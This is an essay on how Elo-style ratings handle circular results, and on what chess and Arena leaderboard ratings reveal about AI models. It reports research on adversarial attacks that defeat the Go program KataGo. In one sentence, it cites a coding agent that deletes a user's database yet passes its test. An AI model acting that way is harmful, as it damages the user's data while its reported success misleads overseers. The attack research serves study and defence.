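Copies can also distort ratings when there is no circle. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, gave an example in which A scores 55 per cent against B, B scores 52 per cent against C, and A scores 90 per cent against C. Ratings fitted to these three players alone predict that A will score 78 per cent against C, which is already too low. They found that the prediction drops to about 63 per cent with ten copies of B.

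Engine lists contain many near-copies, such as successive versions of Stockfish and modified versions like ShashChess. Like the choice of schedule, these near-copies distort the ratings only where the Elo formula mispredicts scores.

### What a rating can express

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to split any table of results into a part that ratings can express and a circular part that they can't. The method converts each score into a rating lead. A player's rating is the average of its leads over the whole pool, counting zero for the player itself. For each pair of players, subtracting the difference in their ratings from the actual lead gives the circular part.

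In the 70 per cent circle, every lead is 147 points. A leads B by 147 and trails C by 147, so its average lead is zero. The same holds for B and C, so the whole table is circular. Ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if, for every three players, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A add up to zero, counting a deficit as a negative lead. Here they add up to about 440 points.

A table can have a circular part even if nobody beats anybody in a circle. In the earlier example of how schedules affect ratings, A led B by 200 points, B led C by 200, and A led C by only 241. The averages are 147 for A, 0 for B and −147 for C. These predict leads of 147, 147 and 294, so A's lead over B and B's lead over C are each 53 points larger than predicted, and A's lead over C is 53 points smaller. The order of the three players is clear, but there is a 53-point circle underneath it. (A whole-database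 fit gives slightly different ratings, because it matches total scores instead of averaging leads.)

Balduzzi and colleagues found three Go programs that beat each other in a circle. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using only its value network, which judges positions, and the other only its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was an older program, Zen.

| Pairing | Actual score | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
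|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension of Elo that gives each player two more numbers, x and y, and adds x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B to A's lead over B. This term can represent players who beat each other in a circle because, when their (x, y) points are evenly spaced around a circle, each player can have an advantage over the next. Some improvement was to be expected, since the extension uses three numbers per player instead of one. Lanctot and colleagues say the extension also doesn't protect against copies.

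Ratings from a running update can settle down even when players beat each other in a circle. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that exactly one set of ratings makes everyone's expected gains and losses cancel out, provided that the pairings connect all the players. The ratings then tend to stay near those values, which a fit to the whole database would also produce.

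However, the values depend on who plays whom. If A and C never meet in the 70 per cent circle, A comes first, 294 points above C. If A and B never meet, B leads A by 294 points, and if B and C never meet, C leads B by the same margin. Whoever arranges the matches can therefore put any of the three on top. Hamilton and colleagues proved that the values depend on the pairings in some way whenever the leads don't add up exactly. Their proof assumes that the chance of each pairing stays fixed. They note that if organisers choose opponents by current rating, as chess websites usually do, the ratings may not settle.

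A single number can even put players in the wrong order when one of them beats all the others. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of such cases. For example, suppose A scores 55 per cent against both B and C, and B scores 95 per cent against C. With 100 games in each pairing, A collects 110 points and B collects 140. Because B beats C so heavily, the Elo fit rates B 77 points above A. It predicts that B will score 61 per cent against A, but B scores only 45.

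Bertrand and colleagues suggested giving each player a second number, called consistency. The predicted lead is the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. A player with low consistency scores closer to 50 per cent against everybody, as A does here. They tested the method, including versions with more numbers per player, by hiding 20 per cent of the pairings in data from a range of games. On average, it predicted the hidden results better than Elo and the extension by Balduzzi and colleagues, which uses more numbers.

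### How common are circles?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that circles are most common among middling players. They compared a game to a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of circularity at that level. Middling players can have many styles, and some styles work especially well against others. Near the top there are fewer good ways to play, so results depend more on skill.

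To test this, they made about 1,000 players for each of several games by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random choices. They also included players that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. All nine real games they studied had the expected shape. That is encouraging for a list of elite engines, but several of the games were very small, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and Go on a 3×3 board.

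They also proved that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The players in the proof identify themselves to each other through their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. Nobody would enter such players in a tournament, so we can learn little about real rating lists from the circle's size.

Human games give a more direct test. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected more than a billion records from Lichess and another chess server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They sorted the players into rating bands, calculated how each band scored against every other, and counted the sets of three bands that beat each other in a circle. These circles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, and became rarer above and below that range.

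This agrees with the spinning top, but the method may have exaggerated the shape. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo's prediction instead, and Elo's predictions can never form a circle. These missing matchups are probably most common at the extremes, where there are the fewest players. The count also treats a tiny advantage as a win, and averaging everyone in a band hides circles among individual players.

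Bertrand and colleagues looked at individual players instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results had no circles. The StarCraft II results were less orderly, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess result covers only the main pattern, so smaller circles could remain, but it is good evidence that a single order describes strong human players fairly well.

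For engines, a measure from Hamilton and colleagues could answer the question directly. It divides 1 plus the size of the circular part by 1 plus the size of the part that ratings can express, so a value above 1 means that the circular part is larger. The value is about 3.1 for the 70 per cent circle and about 0.45 for the three players with leads of 200, 200 and 241 points. But the calculation needs a result for every pairing, and in simulations with three players, an accurate value required more than 1,000 games per pair.

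CCRL's data fall far short of that. The 3,814 programs on its 40/15 list in May 2024 could form about 7.3 million pairings, but the list covered fewer than 1.9 million games. At 30 games a match, that is enough for fewer than 1 per cent of the pairings. Searching for circles in 30-game matches would also produce many false ones. If three engines are equally strong and luck decides each match, they will form a circle a quarter of the time.

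Frequent draws limit how much any circle among the top engines can distort their ratings. Suppose three engines draw 90 per cent of their games, and each wins 60 per cent of its decisive games against the next engine in the circle. Each then leads the next by about 7 rating points, and adding a copy of one engine would shift the others' ratings by less than 2 points. A distortion of that size matters little over most of the list, but it could matter at the top, where only 7 points separated Stockfish and Reckless on the Chess324 list of September 2026.

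### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The best-known circle involving a superhuman program comes from Go. The program KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games. That win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 600 points over KataGo, yet most amateurs can beat the attacker.

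The attacker learned by playing thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Its training used less than 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

An early version of the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker learned to get it to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. This method won 72 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move. Human experts learned to use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

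Wang and colleagues presented this as a challenge to the spinning top, which suggests that few circles should involve very strong players. But the attacker is not a very strong player, and the circle includes an amateur as well as a superhuman program. Czarnecki and colleagues also sampled their players mostly from general search methods, which are unlikely to produce a specialist like the attacker. Circles may be rare among good all-round players even though a good player can have a weakness that a bad one can exploit.

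If the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo beat an amateur and the amateur beat the attacker, each 97 per cent of the time, and all three pairs played equally often, all three players would get the same fitted rating. An ordinary list would not show this problem, because nobody would have entered the attacker, and KataGo's high rating would still correctly predict its results against normal opponents. But if someone entered many copies of the attacker, KataGo's rating would fall, as C's did when B was copied.

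KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness. From December 2022, a small share of its training games started from positions that contained the ring attack, and later versions learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against these versions. They also tried a defence of their own, with nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other. In this table, search steps are KataGo's budget for each move:

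| KataGo's defence | Type of attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
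| Nine rounds of training | ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues estimated that this version of KataGo was superhuman with only 64 search steps, so every search budget in the table was more than enough for superhuman play against ordinary opponents.

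The researchers also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a design first used for images. The new program played at professional level but still lost to ring attacks, so KataGo's original network design was not the cause. They suspected self-play, because a program that only faces an opponent that plays the same way may never have to learn about certain positions.

The three defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. The work ended in 2024 without a solution. The new rings differed from the old ones in size and shape, but this makes little difference to a person because beginners can learn the defence easily.

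### Rankings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a way of rating players that gives the same ratings when copies of a player are added. It uses a game in which two managers each secretly choose a player from the same pool, and the two chosen players face each other. Each manager wants a mixture of choices that the other cannot beat on average. A player's rating is its average lead against that mixture. In the 70 per cent circle, each manager should choose A, B and C a third of the time, and all three players get a rating of zero. If someone adds a copy of B, the two Bs share B's third, and all the ratings stay at zero.

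When the results contain no circular part, both managers always choose the best player. Each player's rating is then its distance behind the leader, which is rated 0. Adam Hair once asked CCRL's readers about this scale, which has the drawback that unchanged engines lose points as stronger ones appear.

Nash averaging can also be unstable. Suppose A scores 82 per cent against B, and B scores 82 per cent against C. If C scores 50.1 per cent against A, the three form a circle and all get a rating of zero. If A instead scores 50.1 per cent against C, A beats both, and B drops to about 260 points below A even though B's own results are the same. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged that small changes can cause such jumps. On a chess list, a few lucky games between two other engines could decide whether B is joint first or far behind.

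Lanctot and colleagues proposed using voting rules instead. Each game or task provides a ranking of the players, which counts as a vote, and a voting rule combines the votes. Suppose three players compete in five events. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, so Elo rates them equally. A voting rule that selects the player who beats each rival in a majority of events would choose C.

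Which rule to use depends on what matters most:

| Voting rule | Chooses a player who beats every rival | Ignores copies | If two sets of votes agree on a winner, so does their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (points for each place) | no | no | yes |
| Copeland (counts rivals beaten) | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs (largest majorities first) | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

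No rule that names a definite winner can have both the first and last of these properties. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by giving each player a probability of winning, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would win more votes on average. In a simple circle, every player has some chance of winning. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues set aside every player with a chance of winning and repeat the calculation for the rest.

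Voting needs no common scale, so an evaluator can combine a time in one event with a score in another and decide how much each should count. But a vote records only who did better, not by how much. This loses little in chess, because a game has only three possible results. However, the final ranking also doesn't predict scores. If it puts Stockfish above Reckless, we still don't know whether to expect Stockfish to score 51 points or 90 from 100 games.

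*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of Nash averaging to more than two players and to games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The method considers stable joint plans, which assign a probability to each combination of the players' choices so that no player would gain on average by ignoring the plan and always making the same choice. Among these, it picks one under which players who ignore the plan lose as much as possible. A choice's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is never above zero. For two-player contests such as chess, the ratings match those from Nash averaging, including the jumps.

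The extra generality lets evaluators treat the choice of task as a third player. Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, and found four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each did especially well on a different task. Elo instead ranked the models in an order close to that of their average scores, which depend on the tasks in the benchmark. Adding copies of a task would change the averages but not the deviation ratings. But the method gives most weight to tasks that separate the top models, so its ratings may reveal little about how models perform on the tasks a particular user cares about.

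These methods usually need results for every combination of players and tasks. Anyone applying them to a list with as many gaps as CCRL's would first have to estimate the missing results. Using Elo to do so would bring back the assumption the methods were meant to avoid.

Nash averaging, maximal lotteries and deviation ratings also don't show what a circle means for someone choosing a player. In a pool containing only KataGo, the attacker and an amateur, all three methods would rate the players as tied. The tie would be a warning to someone who expects hostile opponents, but a poor guide for someone who wants the best program for analysing ordinary games.

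## Does a high game rating say anything about other tasks?

An accurate chess rating predicts a program's results at chess. Concluding from a high rating that the program is capable at other tasks requires assuming that chess depends on abilities those tasks also need, such as planning ahead, and that the program wins by using those abilities rather than a method that works only in chess. Using ratings to track AI progress also requires assuming that programs that gain rating points get better at other tasks.

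### What a game has that most work lacks

Chess has fixed rules and undisputed results. It is also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent has every reason to punish mistakes. A stronger opponent makes the test harder without anyone having to write new questions.

Fixing a software fault or proving a theorem involves no opponent. Evaluators can still produce ratings by giving two models the same tasks and recording which does better on each, but these ratings don't measure how much either model achieved. Suppose model A fixes 90 of 100 software faults, and model B fixes 80 of the same 90. A wins ten comparisons and the other 90 are ties, so A scores 55 per cent and leads by 35 rating points. If A had fixed only 20 faults and B had fixed ten of those 20, A would still lead by 35 points, although neither model would be very useful.

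A test with an absolute score shows how much of the test a model can complete. In MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch, working alone, sometimes for weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56 per cent in July. By November, the best score in Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page comparing several models, was 98 per cent. Ratings would have shown how far each leader was ahead of its rivals, but not this rise from about half of the test to nearly all of it.

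Ratings also don't show whether a result is good enough to use. A proof with one gap would beat a proof with three gaps, but neither proves the theorem. Absolute scores can have a similar problem. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the user's database and then passes the test because it returns the correct code.

### Strong engines and weak chess players

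Stockfish satisfies neither of the last two premises. It wins by searching chess positions. Another 100 rating points would not help it fix a software bug, because it can't read a description of one.

A model can also excel at other tasks while playing only moderately good chess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. It plays chess at about the level of a good club player. In November 2026 its rating was 1996 on Lichess's scale for long games, or very roughly 1760 on FIDE's.

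That figure comes from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2*, which rates language models by having them play engines of known strength. Glicko-2 is a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The list's four anchors are a program that moves at random, fixed at 400, two Maia bots at 1628 and 1816, and the engine Eubos at 2357. Models receive the position and the earlier moves as text and reply with a move. After an illegal move, a model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

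OpenAI's models show what happens when one reads such a list as a record of progress. Where the list includes several levels of reasoning effort, this table uses "high", except for GPT-5, which has only a "medium" entry with a comparable amount of reasoning:

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
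| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1085 | 688 to 1482 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |

GPT-5.5 was rated more than 1,200 points below a model from 2023, and slightly below a program that moves at random. Even its best setting reached only 523. If these ratings measured general capability, OpenAI's models would have become much worse between 2023 and April 2026, and then gained about 1,600 points in five months. Differences in how much chess the models saw in training could explain part of this pattern, but the ratings don't show whether they do.

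Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the language models with 2243 points, but from only 13 games, with a range of 2038 to 2449. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February, was second with 2178. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1867 from 11 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro's range overlapped with those of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which also ranked below it.

These ratings may overstate the strength of the top models. Eubos won 63 of its 64 games and drew the other. The Elo formula predicts that score against opponents about 840 points weaker. If Eubos mostly played the leading models, it is much further ahead of them than their ratings show. The list's maintainer also expects language models to do worse against humans, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. Human players exploited such a weakness in KataGo with the ring attack.

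### Illegal moves

Language models, unlike engines, sometimes make illegal moves, and the rules for handling these moves can change a model's rating a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move was legal 99.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5's was legal 97.2 per cent of the time. If the errors came at random, GPT-6 Astra would make two or more illegal first attempts in about 2 per cent of 40-move games, and GPT-5.5 would in about 31 per cent. Part of the gap between their ratings may therefore come from forfeited games.

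Some testers give the model a list of the legal moves. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary written by Claude, reports that such a list raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent. It also gives Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 similar ratings, 1149 and 1119, but they are more than 1,500 points apart on the engine-anchored list. A machine-written summary is weak evidence for exact figures, but a disagreement this large suggests that the way testers present the game strongly affects the results.

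A model can also lose its turn because a program can't read its answer. *ChessArena* (2025) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. In one mode without a list of legal moves, 51.1 per cent of o3's answers had the wrong format and 1.6 per cent were illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts both kinds of failure as illegal moves. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how reliably a model plays, but it makes chess skill hard to separate from the ability to follow instructions.

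*LLM CHESS* (2025) separates them partly by testing in two stages. More than 50 models each played 30 games as Black against a player that moves at random. The best then played the engine Komodo Dragon, whose skill levels start at a rating of about 250 and rise in steps of 125. The highest rating any model reached was 758. According to the notes to the project's leaderboard, *LLM Chess*, most models in 2024 either broke the rules of the test or failed to win within the 200-move limit. By 2025 the better reasoning models could follow the rules and win in time. The 758 here and the 1996 on the engine-anchored list come from different pools, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the best models improved.

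None of the models in *ChessArena* beat Maia-1100, the weaker of the two Maia bots. GPT-6 Astra is now rated 368 points above that bot, so the best general models have improved at chess. They are still far below the best engines. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says Stockfish would beat every frontier model "without a doubt".

### The case for testing AI with games

Google made that concession while announcing Game Arena, a public platform on which AI models play each other at chess and other games. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science competition company, launched it in August 2025. Google argued that a model may do well on an ordinary test because it has seen the answers in its training data, and that tests stop separating models once most of them score close to 100 per cent. In a game the result is clear, and the difficulty rises as the opponents improve.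 Games also require planning, strategy and adaptation, which Google called a robust signal of "general problem-solving intelligence". *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement that described the platform as an "objective & evergreen benchmark".

Game Arena opened with a knockout tournament between eight models, which o3 won. Its ranking came from a separate competition in which every model played every other. Google had planned over a hundred matches per pair, and the first list used at least 40, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The models received only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. The organisers estimated o3's equivalent human rating at 1686 and that of the runner-up, Grok 4, at 1395. Chessdom noted that engines need a rating of about 3000 to enter the main computer championship.

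In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presented their large gain over the Gemini 2.5 models as evidence of rapid progress. The same update added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to find out who is lying. Kelly wrote that chess, unlike the real world, is a game of perfect information.

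Google is right that models can't memorise whole games against new opponents as they can memorise answers, and that a game has a definite winner. These advantages make chess a good test of chess ability, but they don't show that it measures general problem-solving. The organisers have also added other games, which suggests they don't think chess covers enough of general problem-solving.

The ban on tools also matters because a model that can write and run software could run Stockfish and play at its level. The model's low rating therefore describes what it can do without help. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) instead gives models an hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft, test it in practice games and improve it. Each finished program plays every other program six times, and the benchmark fits Elo ratings to all the games. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically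 tied for first place. This is still a game rating, but models earn it by writing software, so its link to other software work is much more direct.

### Do chess scores go with other scores?

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on chess without an opponent. It consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. A model gets a point only if it names that move, and an illegal move counts as a wrong answer. To create the positions, Epoch started games with random moves and let weakened versions of Stockfish play on. It kept positions in which the weakened engine had missed the best move, and removed those where the answer was an obvious capture.

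When the test came out in December 2025, no frontier model reached 40 per cent. By November 2026 the best score was 79 per cent, but Epoch had revised the test in October, so the scores are not exactly comparable. The two best of five human players, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, each solved 75 per cent of a sample of 20 puzzles. These human scores are imprecise because the sample was so small, and its puzzles were slightly harder than the full set.

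Epoch says that "the broader significance of chess is low". It runs the test because chess plausibly requires planning and spatial reasoning, and because new puzzles are easy to make.

Some evidence suggests that models that do well at chess also do well at other tasks. *LLM CHESS* found a correlation of 0.686 between chess performance and scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). But the p-value was 0.089, so a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 9 per cent of the time if the two were unrelated. Together, these figures imply that the comparison included only about seven models.

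*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* grouped 27 tests by how similarly models scored on them. It measured the distance between two tests as the average difference in a model's standing on each, using only models that had taken both. Three grouping methods all put Epoch's chess puzzles with tests of software engineering, website building and other economically useful work. The author guessed that all of these tasks need multi-step reasoning, but warned that many pairs of tests had few models in common and did not expect the groups to last.

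Chess may not be special in this respect. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on different tests and found a median correlation of 0.73. For tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. Much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. The correlation can be much weaker among models of similar age.

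Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026, are a good example. They have the same overall score on an index that Epoch calculates from many tests, but their individual results differ widely:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess Puzzles | 51% | 21% |
| MirrorCode (rebuilding programs) | 9% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 76% | 79% |
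| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27% | 27% |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 74% | 47% |

Someone choosing between the two models by chess score would pick Gemini, which is a poor choice for rebuilding a program. The models do equally well on the hardest mathematics problems, despite the 30-point gap in chess. One pair of models can't rule out a correlation, but it shows that chess scores may reveal little about how two models of the same age compare on other tasks.

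### Why the correlation does not extend to Stockfish

Even if general models with high game ratings also tended to do well on other tasks, that would not be evidence that a chess engine can do those tasks. Among schoolchildren, marks in arithmetic probably go with marks in reading, because things like good teaching and regular attendance help with both. That correlation doesn't extend to a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than any of the children but can't read.

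Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why general models tend to improve at many things together. One underlying ability may make a model better at apparently unrelated tasks. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch sees a little evidence for the second, because Claude models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer and less good at advanced mathematics and vision. It cites AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as an example of a separate ability from earlier AI.

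Neither explanation applies to Stockfish. Its developers have improved its search and chess evaluation, but have not trained a general ability or worked on other tasks. A high chess score in a general model may be a sign of something else that helps with other work, which Stockfish lacks.

A general model's chess rating can also become a poor guide to its ability at other tasks if developers train it specifically for chess. *ChessArena* included Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small language model with extra chess training. When it received a list of legal moves, it ranked fifth, ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. Without the list, it ranked 28th, and 30.7 per cent of its moves were illegal. If developers competed for first place on a chess rating list, the ratings would increasingly reflect this kind of training.

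In October 2026, Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released Queen, a language model that uses part of a chess engine. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes how Queen chooses a move and then explains the choice in words. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero processes the board for Queen's small language model. The network alone was rated 2987 and Queen 2697. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and was rated 514. Queen almost certainly plays better chess than GPT-6 Astra, and Stockfish plays better than either, so a chess rating list that included all three would rank them in the reverse order of how many other tasks they can do.

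## Do Elo leaderboards of language models share these faults?

Arena, the best-known rating list for language models, uses people's votes instead of game results. A visitor types in any question or request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then fits ratings to all the votes, much as CCRL fits ratings to all its games. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

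The main text list that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. The last column shows the score that the Elo formula predicts for the leader against each of the others:

| Place | Model | Rating | Leader's predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 53% |
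| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 54% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1493 | 55% |

Only 34 points separate first place from fifteenth.

### From votes to ratings

In chess terms, the opponent is the other model, a game is one question and the two models' answers to it, and a draw is a vote for neither.

Until December 2023 the project used a running update, as FIDE does. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), it stopped because the order of the votes affected the ratings too much, a problem Boubdir and colleagues had found that year. Suppose two models start level and each wins ten votes against the other, but A wins the first ten and B the last ten. B finishes 130 points ahead if K is 32, and 4 points ahead if K is 4. Fitting all the votes at once rates the two models equally whatever the order, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to this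 method.

Writing F(d) for the score that the Elo formula predicts for a lead of d points, model A's expected score against model B is now

E = F(R_A − R_B + c)

where c corrects for differences in the style of the two answers. When the styles match, c is zero and a lead of 100 points has its usual meaning, 64 per cent of the votes, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for its own list.

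*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the calculation counts every win or loss twice, and every tie as one win plus one loss. Two ties therefore have the same influence as a win and a loss, as in ordinary Elo, whereas Bayeselo gives draws double weight. The paper also reports that the list's anchor was Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model fixed at 1114. An open-weight model is a sensible anchor because anyone can keep a copy and check that it hasn't changed.

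Ties compress language-model ratings less than draws compress the ratings of top chess engines. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that 35 per cent of votes between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, a 100-point lead calculated from decisive votes alone shrinks to 64 points when ties count as half a win. With 90 per cent draws, as among the top engines, it shrinks to 10.

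### How a vote differs from checkmate

Any two observers will agree on whether a king is in checkmate, but on Arena one visitor decides which answer is better, and another might decide differently. A chess opponent can also exploit a mistake, whereas a language model never sees the other model's answer, so a model loses a vote for a false statement only if the visitor notices it.

In one example from Surge AI, voters preferred an answer that invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The company checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent. It sells human judgements of AI answers, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers judge badly. The figure would also mean more if we knew how often two careful judges disagree about the same answers.

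Even careful voters can't reward ability that a question doesn't need. If two models both explain a recipe well, the one that is better at mathematics gains no advantage. This may be why Claude Fable 5.2 is one point below Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model that costs less than a third as much per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest problems and joined the text list in September, but no OpenAI model is in the top 15. The page fairly describes the list as a ranking of models at "everyday chat".

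### Llama 4 and style control

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it ranked second on LMArena's list, with a score of 1417. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the score belonged to an unreleased version tuned for chatting. According to Surge AI, this version answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. LMArena said, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

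Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the model ranked 15th of 101 at its release on Epoch's index of many tests. A model's place on Arena can therefore depend heavily on tuning that has little to do with its other abilities.

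Arena's main remedy is style control, the correction c in the formula. It estimates how much differences in length and formatting between two answers influence voters, then removes that influence from the models' ratings. Bayeselo corrects for White's first-move advantage in a similar way. Style control has been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*.

The correction has limits. The Decoder reported that the tuned Llama 4 fell only from second to fifth place with style control on, still far above the released version's 32nd. So either length and formatting explained little of its advantage, or voters liked other features that the correction doesn't cover, such as a friendly tone. When longer answers are better because they contain more useful information, the correction may also take away credit that a model deserves. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that style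 has different effects in web search, so Arena returned the search list to the ordinary formula in August 2025 while it studied them.

Arena also rates models in separate categories. In November 2025 it added one for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5 per cent of the total, and eight for occupational fields. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1549 points in the software category, one point ahead of the next model. Even if that is higher than its rating in another category, it doesn't show that the model is better at software, because each category has its own votes and ratings.

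### Private tests and hidden scores

A chess developer can test a new engine at home as often as necessary, but tests on Arena are scarce because each needs thousands of human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site under false names and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

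Picking the best of several scores raises the expected score even if all the models are identical, because the highest score probably owes something to luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect. Their preprint reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called these gains greatly exaggerated. Its own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that Singh and colleagues drew scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, and that this choice determined the result.

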